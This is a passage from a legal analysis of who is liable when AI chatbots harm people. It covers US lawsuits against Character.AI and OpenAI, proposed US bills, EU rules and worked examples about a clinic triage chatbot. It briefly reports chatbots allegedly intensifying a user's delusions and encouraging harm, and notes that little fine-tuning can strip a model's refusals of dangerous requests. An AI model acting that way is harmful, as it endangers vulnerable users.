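Google did not run Character.AI, and its spokesperson told Law360 that Google had not designed any part of the app. Conway still let the claims against Google continue on two grounds.

Under Florida law, a company that supplies a component can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the company substantially helped to build the component into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI had begun at Google, and that Google had provided computing power without which the app could not exist. Conway added that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had already made public.

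Google could also be liable for helping Character Technologies to do wrong, but only if it actually knew about the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Conway thought it plausible that Google knew, because Google's employees had studied the dangers of Google's own models. In 2023 the Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for helping the terrorist group ISIS, which used the platform like everyone else. Conway considered Google's case different because Google had allegedly adapted its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs.

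The ruling therefore does not make cloud companies generally responsible for their customers' AI. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes an unusual history in which the technology began at Google, left it, and partly returned. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a licence to Character Technologies' model and rehired both founders. Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". Character Technologies might therefore have been unable to pay, which helps explain why Google's position mattered so much.

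No court decided whether any of the defendants was liable. ABC 17 News reported that they settled with Garcia in January 2026, along with four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). So we don't know how a jury would have divided responsibility between Google and Character Technologies, or whether an appeals court would have agreed with Conway.

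### *Raine* and the later cases

The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability after their teenage son's suicide. OpenAI responded that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The case is now part of the San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which began with twelve suits (National Law Review, 2026, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*). At a hearing in July 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers said they expected the number of suits to double to at least fifty (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

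These cases do not yet show much about who in a supply chain should answer for harm. OpenAI both develops ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so a ruling against it would not show whether it was liable as the developer or as the deployer. Some suits also name its business partner Microsoft. In one of them, the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's delusions before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025). A ruling on Microsoft's liability would reveal more about who in the chain is liable.

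Mondaq reported that the court in *Raine* had not decided whether OpenAI owed the boy a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death. At the start of December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold a developer responsible.

### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. The bill would make developers primarily liable under federal law, but it had not moved beyond introduction by the end of August 2026, according to PolicyRisk.

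Under the bill, a developer would be liable if it caused harm by designing its system carelessly, failing to give an adequate warning, or breaking an express promise about the system. It would also be strictly liable for a defective system that was unreasonably dangerous, however careful the developer had been. The bill's definition of "design" includes the choice of training data and any unexpected behaviour that appears in the system, so a developer couldn't escape liability by arguing that nobody had designed the behaviour.

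A deployer would be liable in the same way only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to release the deployer from the suit on request, as long as the developer was before the court and could pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer might have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. Developers could not use their contracts with deployers to limit their liability unreasonably, so some of the terms Fernandez found would have no effect.

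This is almost the reverse of making the deployer answer first. It is fair to a small business that buys a chatbot and uses it as the developer intended. But a deployer can be careless without changing the system or misusing it on purpose, and the bill does little to address that case. The bill is also unclear about cases where both the developer and the deployer are at fault. Each would be "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of the harm that its own conduct caused, which is not how joint and several liability normally works. National Law Review raises a different concern, that the bill would apply to harms that occurred before it became law.

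### Unforeseen uses and misuse

Developers object that they can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known what he planned. A related objection is that misuse doesn't make a general tool defective, just as a kitchen knife isn't badly designed because a murderer used it.

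But the law does not normally require a company to foresee the particular victim. In *Garcia*, Conway applied a Florida rule under which people who create a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control it. By that standard, a chatbot company can foresee that some of its users will be mentally ill. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 630,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users. The AI LEAD Act would similarly cover misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee.

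The knife comparison also leaves out how much control the developer keeps. A knife maker can't see what its customers cut, but a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can program it to recognise some dangerous conversations and respond differently. Whether OpenAI should have done so in the Florida case depends partly on what the man told ChatGPT. If he never revealed his plans, the objection is a good one.

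The objection is also good when an integrator uses a model for something the developer has forbidden and the developer has no reason to suspect it. It is much weaker when the developer's sales staff sell the model to hospitals.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its model gives up much of this control. Anyone can download a copy, remove its safeguards and use it without the developer's knowledge. Critics of developer liability worry that developers would stop publishing their models if they had to pay for harm that others caused with them, and that researchers and small companies would lose access to models they can study and adapt.

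Fernandez, by contrast, opposes exempting every open model from liability. The developer knows that it won't be able to correct or withdraw the model later, so it should consider the consequences before publishing. An exemption would also encourage companies to call a dangerous product "open source" to avoid liability. Fernandez would accept some exceptions, such as for purely academic use.

She is right that giving up control on purpose should not be an excuse, but strict liability for every later use would probably stop much useful publication. A university can't charge for downloads to cover the cost of harm, and it may not be able to insure against what millions of strangers might do. A fairer rule would hold publishers responsible for dangers they could have found and reduced before release.

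The AI LEAD Act's limit on strict liability may not help model publishers. A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification that the developer did not authorise and could not reasonably have anticipated. But anyone who publishes a model can anticipate that somebody will remove its safeguards, so a court might still hold the publisher liable.

### A shield for developers who disclose

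In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a different bargain in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect developers from civil liability for an AI system's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card (a document describing how it trained and tested the model) and the specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known weaknesses and update this information within 30 days of finding an important new one. A developer that acted recklessly or deliberately did wrong would lose the protection.

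The idea resembles an American rule for prescription drugs, which generally lets a manufacturer warn the doctor instead of the patient. A doctor who understands a tool's limits can decide when to rely on it, and the prospect of immunity gives developers a reason to be honest about those limits.

Fernandez would use the same documents for the opposite purpose, treating a model card that describes a danger as evidence that the developer knew about it, and so as a reason to make the developer pay more. This could discourage developers from writing down what they know, whereas the RISE Act could encourage them to describe a weakness instead of fixing it. Under the Act, a patient would lose the right to claim from the company best able to correct the problem, even though a well-informed doctor can't necessarily tell which of the model's answers is wrong. A better compromise would protect a developer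 only from claims that it failed to warn, and leave it liable for a flaw it could reasonably have fixed.

### The developer's liability in the clinic example

The integrator and the clinic can each point to the other's fault, but the developer has a weaker argument that it didn't cause the harm. If the model had given the right advice, the patient would have gone to hospital even without a flag or a nurse. The developer could still argue that a good model would also have advised waiting, because the patient left out a symptom. The patient's lawyers could test this by giving the same messages to an improved version of the model.

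The patient would also need to show that the improved model was a reasonable alternative. Suppose retraining would have cost $3 million and prevented ten losses of $1 million each, while false alarms would have cost another $2 million. The improved model would have saved $5 million overall, so the developer should have adopted it. If the false alarms had cost $20 million, the patient's case would be much weaker.

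A claim for failure to warn is harder to win. The developer had test results showing the weakness, but the patient has to show that the integrator or the clinic would have acted on them. A clinic that assigned forty chats to one nurse might have bought the chatbot even if it had been warned.

The result also depends on whether the rule requires a defect:

| Rule | The original case | If everyone had been careful |
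|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Liable for releasing a model with a known weakness | Not liable |
| US product liability | Liable if a safer design or a warning would have prevented the harm | Probably not liable if no safer design existed, though consumer expectations could lead to a different result |
| Strict liability without a defect | Liable | Liable |

Weil's punitive damages would add little in either case, because a chatbot that misses a stroke doesn't usually reveal a risk of a far larger disaster. The RISE Act would not protect the developer in the original case if the developer had not disclosed its test results. Even full disclosure might not be enough, because it is doubtful that a nurse watching forty patients talk to a chatbot counts as a professional using the chatbot to serve them.

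Under the AI LEAD Act, the integrator would probably count as a developer too, since it built the finished chatbot. The clinic might drop out of the federal suit, because it did not modify the chatbot, and short staffing is not intentional misuse unless the clinic knowingly ignored instructions about how many nurses the system needed. The patient could perhaps sue the clinic separately for negligence under state law, but that would mean bringing two cases about one stroke. The clinic would blame the missing flag in the state case, and the developer would blame the clinic in the federal one.

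## The view that each supplier should answer for its own part

Manufacturers have long bought parts from one another, so courts have rules for deciding who pays when a finished product injures someone. Broadly, each supplier answers for its own part, and the firm that assembles the product answers for the whole. If courts treated AI this way, the developer of a sound model would not be liable for a faulty chatbot that somebody else built with it. But a data supplier, developer or integrator whose own work was faulty could not avoid liability by blaming the others.

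### The American component-parts rule

The rule on component suppliers that helped keep Google in the *Garcia* case also appears in a 1998 summary of product liability law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under this rule, a supplier is liable for harm caused by a defect in its own part, or by a defect that arose when the part was integrated into a product, if the supplier took a substantial role in the integration.

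A tyre maker is therefore liable when a flaw in the tyre causes a blowout, but the maker of a sound bolt is not liable for the bad design of a car that contains it. *Product Liability* (Fischer, 2002) uses these examples to explain the rule. A bolt maker would otherwise have to inspect its customers' designs, although it knows much less about cars than they do.

A supplier's duty is harder to decide when its part is dangerous only in some products. In *Beauchamp v. Russell*, a worker was trying to clear a jammed box-stacking machine when its plates closed on him. The machine was switched off, but its lines still held air pressure. The valve maker had not designed the machine, and it sold the same valve for many others. The court still let a jury decide whether the valve maker should have warned the firms that bought the valve. The valve maker could learn how the valve behaved more cheaply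 than those firms could, and there was evidence that one set of instructions would have suited them all.

Courts have been more lenient toward the manufacturer of Teflon, an industrial material that some companies used in medical implants. The manufacturer sold very little Teflon for implants, and testing it for that purpose would probably have cost more than those sales brought in. A duty to test would therefore have given the manufacturer a strong reason to stop selling Teflon for any medical use. Fischer thinks it was better to leave the testing to the companies that made the implants.

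For cases in between, he recommends three questions from *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1978). Ford had made a truck chassis, which another company turned into a garbage truck. The truck had no alarm to warn people behind it, and it reversed into someone. The court asked at what stage the industry usually installed such alarms, which company knew more about the danger, and when it was most practical to install one. Ford was not liable, because the chassis had many uses that didn't require an alarm and the other company knew more about garbage trucks.

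Fischer finds these questions more useful than asking whether a supplier took a substantial role in the design. In a Rhode Island case, a company, Colmar, had chosen the parts for a conveyor that later caught a worker's arm. The court let the claim against Colmar continue because Colmar had helped design the conveyor. But Colmar said the contractor had to custom-make the missing guard on site. If that was true, Colmar had helped design the conveyor but could not have supplied the guard.

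Dividing a precaution between two firms can also waste money. Suppose one firm must spend $23 to find a danger and warn about it, another must spend $25 to guard against it, and the expected harm is $35. Each firm would rather do its own part than face liability for $35, so together they spend $48 to prevent a loss of $35. Fischer takes this example from an earlier article by Richard Cunningham and concedes that the formula that would correct the problem is too complicated for courts to use.

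### Botero Arcila's factors

In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila applies the law on parts and raw materials to AI. She divides the life of an AI system into programming, fine-tuning and implementation, and points out that different firms may handle each stage or supply components for it, such as labelled data. She thinks courts should consider:

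- the relative expertise of the firms involved;
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient;
- the setting in which the system is deployed;
- whether the supplier of a component should foresee particular uses and risks;
- how far each firm participated in the outcome that caused the harm.

A general-purpose model resembles Teflon because it has thousands of uses and the developer can't test them all, but it also resembles the air valve because some of its weaknesses appear in every product built on it. If a model tends to understate urgent symptoms, the developer can measure this once and send every customer the same warning, but the developer can't decide for every customer how a doubtful case should reach a nurse. The factors therefore suggest holding the developer responsible for finding and disclosing the model's general weaknesses, and the integrator responsible for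 making the finished product safe in a clinic.

A developer that helps a particular customer build its product, as Google allegedly did with Character.AI, takes on more responsibility.

The developer might not have to warn patients directly. American courts often excuse the supplier of a part from warning the public if it has adequately warned the firm that makes the finished product. Fischer lists that firm's reliability among the factors courts consider, so a developer could not rely on an integrator that it had reason to think would fail to pass on the warning.

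The comparison with physical parts works less well when the boundaries between parts are unclear. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) counts system prompts, safety filters, fine-tuning tools and user preferences as components, and points out that the list depends on the level of detail. A tyre remains a separate object after it is fitted to a car, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the same weights that the developer's training produced. An investigator may therefore need a copy of the original model to see what the integrator changed.

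In a report for Mozilla (2025), Botero Arcila recommends that firms along the chain share responsibility where someone can show that they were at fault. She would also have courts and regulators apply product liability or another strict rule in some cases.

### When a firm becomes a "provider" in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties, mostly on "providers", and leaves compensation to other laws. A provider is a firm that puts a model or a finished system on the market under its own name. One supply chain can therefore have two providers, such as the developer of a model and the integrator that builds a chatbot on it.

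Under Article 25, another firm can become the provider of a high-risk system, meaning one with a sensitive use such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency medical triage. This happens if the firm does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

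A firm can become the provider of a high-risk AI system without realising it. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job candidates. The company becomes the provider even if a person checks the results.

The new provider then needs to know how the system works. In July 2026, the EU amended Article 25 to specify more precisely what the original provider must share. Under the amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this includes technical documentation, known limitations and "failure modes", and access for testing. Anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider what information and access the provider will get. The amendment extended this second duty to suppliers of AI models.

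These duties would help suppliers pass warnings down the chain. But the original provider does not have to cooperate under the first duty if it has clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer may therefore be able to avoid that duty with a sentence in its terms of use. The duty to make a written agreement has no such exception.

The same amendment delayed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 25. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to an independent guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that are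 supposed to check compliance. Until the delayed rules apply, integrators must rely mainly on a more general duty, in force since August 2025, that requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for firms that build on them.

### How much modification creates a new model

Article 25 covers high-risk systems but doesn't specify when a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, the firm becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Its duties then cover only the modification.

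Very few firms will reach that threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The computing power needed for ordinary training rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so an integrator would have to train the model on about 5 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. If it used 10 million tokens of medical dialogue, it would reach one 500,000th of that amount.

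The rule is simple to apply because a firm can at least estimate its computing power. But Hacker and Holweg point out that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour drastically. They would keep the threshold and add a structured check for new dangers, so that a firm whose modification created a major risk would also become a provider. This would catch more of the risky modifications, though small firms would have to judge risks that even the developer may not understand well.

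### Who is liable under the revised Product Liability Directive

The EU is also changing its rules on compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A chatbot on the market before that date stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it later.

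Member states must pass national laws to implement the directive by the same date. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't use the directive to sue a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. People with the same injury may therefore have different rights in different countries for a while.

Three kinds of firm are liable for a defective product, whether or not they were careless:

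- **The manufacturer** develops or produces the product, sells it under its own name, or makes it for its own use.
- **The component maker** supplies a defective component that makes the finished product defective, if the manufacturer integrated that component or agreed to its integration.
- **The substantial modifier** changes a product in a way that creates or increases a danger, without the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into use.

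If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many AI developers are, the victim can also claim from the importer.

A component maker can escape liability by showing that the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in instructions from its manufacturer. Someone who modifies a product can escape it by showing that the modification didn't affect the defective part. The manufacturer of the finished product has no similar excuse for a defective component it chose to include. American law likewise protects the supplier of a sound part and makes the firm that builds the product answer for all of it. When several firms are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

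A hospital that uses AI usually falls into none of these categories. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) gives the example of a hospital whose software wrongly classifies a patient's tissue as free of cancer, so that treatment comes too late. The software's maker may be liable for it as a product, but the hospital provides a service, so its liability depends mainly on national law. If the hospital had developed the software itself, it might be liable as the manufacturer, though the institute thinks the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether this applies when software and service are closely interwoven.

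The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and private data. They can't use it to claim for discrimination, defamation or money lost through bad financial advice, so those cases depend on other laws.

### Three changes to one model

Hacker and Holweg would like the AI Act and the directive to match, so that anyone who became the provider of a modified model would also become its manufacturer. But they recognise that a firm can be liable without being a provider. In their example, an assistant answers questions about industrial machines using an out-of-date maintenance database, and a worker is hurt. Connecting a model to an ordinary database doesn't create a new model, so the firm that did it has none of a model provider's duties. It would still have to compensate the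 worker under ordinary liability law if it had been careless about the database.

Suppose that an integrator buys access to a general-purpose model and makes one change before selling a medical chatbot to clinics.

| Change | New provider under the Commission's threshold? | Substantial change on Hacker and Holweg's test? | Could the integrator be liable for an injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt | No | Usually not | Yes, if the prompt makes the chatbot unsafe |
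| Light fine-tuning | No | Usually not | Yes, if the fine-tuning makes the chatbot unsafe |
| Removal of safeguards inside the model | Almost certainly not | Yes | Yes |

An integrator might use the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, to tell the chatbot to reassure patients and avoid sending them to hospital unnecessarily. This doesn't require training the model, and Hacker and Holweg think that such a change rarely creates a new provider, though it could if the prompt introduced a major risk. A court considering a missed stroke would care about how the instruction changed the chatbot's advice, even if it took only a minute to write.

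The integrator may not notice what it has changed when it lightly fine-tunes a model. It might train the model on a few thousand conversations with young, healthy patients to make it sound friendlier, and so teach it to treat chest pain as a minor complaint. Hacker and Holweg accept that most light fine-tuning is harmless, but would treat it as a substantial modification when the data is biased or tests show new dangers.

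Removing safeguards shows most clearly the problem with using computing power to judge whether a modification is substantial. An integrator can use very little training to make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, such as questions about extreme doses of a drug. That amount of training would fall far below the Commission's threshold, but Hacker and Holweg consider the change substantial because of the danger it creates.

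The integrator would probably be liable for a defect in all three cases because it built and sold the chatbot, which makes it a manufacturer in its own right. Whether a modification is substantial matters more when a firm changes somebody else's finished product. For example, a clinic that bought the chatbot and rewrote its instructions could become a manufacturer if the new instructions made the chatbot more dangerous.

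Hacker and Holweg would divide liability between the developer and the integrator by running the same tests on the original and the modified model. If only the modified model fails, they would hold the integrator liable. They would generally excuse the developer for problems caused solely by how a customer uses its model, unless it failed to warn the customer about a known limitation.

### Data suppliers

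Firms that supply data are the hardest to fit into this scheme. It is unclear whether a dataset is a component, like a tyre, or information, like a book. The directive does not count information as a product. In the *Krone* case (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable under the old directive for a health column that told readers to leave horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

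There is also a good argument for treating some datasets as components. *Krone* was about a product rather than a component. The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items and raw materials, and its preamble gives live traffic data for a navigation system as an example of a digital service that can be part of a product. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* makes a similar point about models, which companies might also try to describe as information. But a navigation system uses traffic data while it runs, whereas a model may never use its training data again once it has learned from it. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide whether training a model on a dataset counts as integrating it.

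Under American law on raw materials, a supplier of coffee beans contaminated with arsenic would be liable for the poisoning, but a supplier of ordinary foam is not liable if a customer makes unsafe dishes out of it. A company that sells medical dialogues with the wrong labels is more like the coffee supplier, because the data is bad for the purpose it was sold for. Someone who publishes a general collection of web pages is more like the foam supplier, since others decide how to clean and use it. For this law to apply, American courts would first have to accept that a dataset is a product.

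The LAION-5B dataset was both general and contaminated. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022 as a list of more than five billion links to web images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed, but this did not change the models that developers had already trained.

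LAION was well placed to prevent this, because it could have checked the links against databases of known abuse images once for everyone who used the list. The developers could also have checked the images before training, and LAION had advised against using the dataset for finished industrial products. LAION and the developers both had some responsibility by the standards of *Verge*.

Even if the revised directive had applied at the time, someone seeking compensation from LAION under it would have faced several obstacles. A list of links very likely counts as information, and LAION gave it away. The claimant would also have had to show that a few of these images, among billions, had made a model defective and so caused an injury that the directive covers.

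The EU has instead placed the duty on the firm that offers the image generator. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce sexual images of children. The amending regulation mentions cleaning the training data as one possible safeguard. Placing the duty on this firm makes sense because it can test what its generator produces, whereas a dataset's publisher may not know who has downloaded the dataset. But this approach does nothing for the people in the original images, who are harmed when a list helps others find those images, whether or not anyone trains a model on it.

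### Models published for anyone to use

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a model on these terms, and a company builds it into a chatbot that it sells, the company answers for defects in the model as well as in its own work. It can't recover damages from the university under the directive. The company can at least test the model before selling the product and charge its customers enough to cover the risk.

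A publisher can lose this protection if its activity is commercial. Charging for the software makes it commercial, and so does requiring personal data in exchange, unless the publisher uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether giving away a model to attract customers to paid services counts as commercial. Some licences may also be too restrictive to count as open source. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

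The exemption leaves a gap when there is no company between the publisher and the user. If a hobbyist downloads a free medical model and follows its bad advice, perhaps nobody is liable under the directive. The hobbyist could still sue the publisher for negligence under national law, but would have to show that the publisher had been careless. A clinic that downloads the same model and builds its own chatbot for patients could be liable as the manufacturer, because it has probably made a product for its own use.

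The AI Act treats open models less consistently. It excuses their developers from the general duty to document a model for other firms, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". It also excuses open-source suppliers from making written agreements with the providers of high-risk systems, but not when they supply general-purpose models. Read literally, the Act requires an agreement between the publisher of such a model and every firm that builds a high-risk system with it, although the publisher may never learn that those firms exist.

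### Each part of the clinic's chatbot

In the clinic example, the component-parts rule would lead an American court to look at each supplier's work separately.

The data supplier sold mislabelled dialogues, so its part was defective in itself. The patient would have to persuade the court that a dataset can be a product, and that the model would not have understated the symptoms if the labels had been correct.

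The **developer** already had test results showing the weakness and could easily have told the integrator. This resembles the air valve case. If the developer sold the model for medical use, the model was arguably defective too. The developer would have a better argument if it had sold a general-purpose model, forbidden medical uses and had no reason to suspect this use. Even then, its silence about a danger it had found would be harder to excuse than the Teflon maker's failure to look for one.

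The integrator built the finished chatbot and removed the flag, so it would answer for both the missing flag and the defective model it included. Under the questions from *Verge*, it was clearly the right firm to provide the flag, because it knew how the chatbot would fit into a clinic's work and the developer probably didn't.

The **clinic** supplied no part, so it would not be liable as a supplier, and neither would the nurse or the patient. The clinic would still answer for its staffing under ordinary negligence law.

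In the EU, the result would be similar for a chatbot sold after 9 December 2026. The integrator would be liable as the manufacturer and the developer as the maker of a defective component. The developer might argue that the fault lay in the chatbot's design, because a flag would have caught the error. That defense should fail if the model was unsafe for the use it was sold for, since the missing flag only let its bad advice go uncorrected. The integrator might argue that it didn't alter the part of the model that gave the advice, but it would still be liable for the whole chatbot. If the clinic had renamed the chatbot and presented it to patients as its own, it could be liable as a manufacturer too.

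If everyone had been careful, the patient would still need to show that the chatbot was defective. European judges would ask whether the public was entitled to expect a triage chatbot to recognise these symptoms. The European Law Institute stresses that software isn't defective merely because it caused harm, so the patient could lose even under strict liability.

In the original version, the rule identifies several faulty parts, but nothing in those parts shows how much of the $1,000,000 each supplier should pay.

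## The view that all contributors should be liable together

Some lawyers think that a victim should not have to work out how much each firm in the supply chain owes. They prefer joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover the full amount from any one of the liable firms and leaves the firms to settle their shares among themselves afterwards. One reason is that victims may need the money quickly. A patient who has had a stroke, for example, needs to pay for care long before the developer, the integrator and the clinic agree on their shares.

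Part of the case for this rule is that the firms hold the contracts, test results and chat records, so they can work out who did what more easily than the patient can. The rule also means that if one firm can't pay, the others bear the loss instead of the patient. The clinic chose the integrator and could have asked whether it was insured, while the patient had no say. But the data supplier can fairly object that it didn't choose the integrator either.

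### From liability gaps to overlaps

*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) argues that the law tends to look for one culprit even when developers, deployers and users have made a technology together. Many AI systems keep changing after release because companies collect data from users and send out updates, so design and use overlap. If the law treats them as separate stages, each party can say the harm arose in another party's stage.

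On this view, there is a liability gap whenever legal liability doesn't match moral responsibility. For example, there is a gap if the law blames a nurse who could not have prevented the harm, or if several firms blame one another until all of them escape liability. There is no gap when lightning strikes someone, because nobody is morally responsible.

To close these gaps, they would presume everyone involved is liable, except anyone who can prove they had no control at all over what happened. Each party's share would depend on how much control or influence it had. Responsibility could rest on fault, on being able to prevent the harm, or on benefiting from the technology. Their example is an autonomous drone that avoids a passenger plane but crashes into someone on the ground. The drone worked as intended and nobody was careless, but the people who made and flew it all wanted its benefits,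 so they could share the cost of the injury.

A duty can also be partial, so an engineer who notices a danger may have to report it but not fix it. In the clinic example, the developer could not restore the flag, but it could have told the integrator that the model understated urgent symptoms. For highly autonomous systems, Custers and colleagues would add fiduciary duties, the strict duties of care and loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. They leave open how a developer could be loyal to everyone its model affects when those people's interests conflict.

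The proposed scheme differs from joint and several liability because each party would pay only its own share. Its presumption would make the patient's case easier to prove, but it would not help if a liable firm had no money. It would also apply to the nurse, who had some control over the chats, though a court might set the nurse's share close to zero. Benefit is a doubtful basis for dividing the loss, since the patient also hoped to benefit from using the chatbot.

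### Recourse under the EU directive

For defective products, the EU has gone further and adopted joint and several liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, lets a firm that has compensated the victim seek "recourse", or contribution, from the other liable firms. National law governs these claims, so the same two firms might divide the same damages differently in two countries. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that an official correction in May 2026 changed by one day.

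A firm's liability to the victim is not reduced because an outsider, such as a hacker or a careless hospital, also contributed to the harm. A contract can't limit this liability, but the victim's own fault can reduce it. The developer and the integrator of the clinic's chatbot could therefore each owe the patient the whole loss, less any reduction for the missing symptom, even though the clinic's short staffing contributed. National law would determine whether they could recover some of that money from the clinic, which the directive doesn't usually cover.

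The one concession to small software makers is that a manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree in the contract not to seek recourse from them. A firm qualifies only if it was small when it put the software on the market, counting any group it belongs to, so a large company can't use a small subsidiary to avoid recourse. The European Union (2024) explains in the directive's preamble that this should support innovation by small firms, and that the manufacturer is liable for the whole product anyway.

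Suppose a start-up had supplied the model in the clinic's chatbot, and the integrator had made such an agreement. If the patient sued the integrator, the start-up would pay nothing. But the agreement doesn't bind the patient, who could still sue the start-up for the full damages, and would have good reason to if the integrator were bankrupt.

### When one firm cannot pay

Suppose a patient suffers a $1,000,000 loss, and a court finds the developer 30% at fault, the integrator 40%, the clinic 20%, the data supplier 5% and the patient 5%. The integrator is insolvent and uninsured, so it cannot pay its $400,000 share.

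If each firm owes only its own share, the patient collects $300,000 from the developer, $200,000 from the clinic and $50,000 from the data supplier, a total of $550,000. The patient bears the other $450,000, though only $50,000 of that reflects the patient's own fault.

Under joint and several liability, the court deducts only the patient's own 5%, and the patient can collect the remaining $950,000 from any solvent firm. If the clinic pays it all, it can claim $300,000 from the developer and $50,000 from the data supplier. That leaves the clinic paying $600,000, which is its own $200,000 plus the integrator's $400,000.

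A court can soften this result by dividing the missing $400,000 among the solvent firms according to their fault. Their fault totals 55 percentage points, so the developer pays 30/55 of the missing share (about $218,200), the clinic 20/55 (about $145,500) and the data supplier 5/55 (about $36,400).

The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 American model law, would also charge part of the missing share to a victim who was at fault. The patient has 5 of the 60 points of fault that don't belong to the integrator. The patient therefore bears 5/60 of $400,000, or about $33,300, on top of the original $50,000, and recovers about $916,700.

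| Rule | Developer pays | Clinic pays | Data supplier pays | Patient recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | $300,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| Joint and several, with the missing share divided among the solvent firms | $518,200 | $345,500 | $86,400 | $950,000 |
| Missing share divided among everyone left, including the patient | $500,000 | $333,300 | $83,300 | $916,700 |

*Amounts are rounded to the nearest $100.*

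Separate shares also give the solvent firms a reason to blame the bankrupt integrator. Each percentage point of fault that the court moves from them to the integrator saves them $10,000 and costs the patient the same amount.

Including the patient in the division treats the patient and the data supplier alike, since each was 5% at fault. That seems arithmetically fair, but the supplier's carelessness endangered other people, while the patient's omission endangered only the patient. If the patient had done nothing wrong, including the patient would make no difference, and the solvent firms would owe the full $1,000,000.

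### When nobody knows whose product it was

Joint liability works best when a court knows which firms contributed to the harm. The Supreme Court of California lacked this knowledge in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Between 1941 and 1971, companies sold the drug DES to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but only after ten years or more. Judith Sindell had developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and neither she nor they could identify which one had made the pills her mother took.

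The *Sindell* court started from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a man and a shot hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court held both hunters liable for all the harm unless one could clear himself. One of the hunters had certainly caused the injury, but in *Sindell* only five companies were before the court, and perhaps none of them had made the pills.

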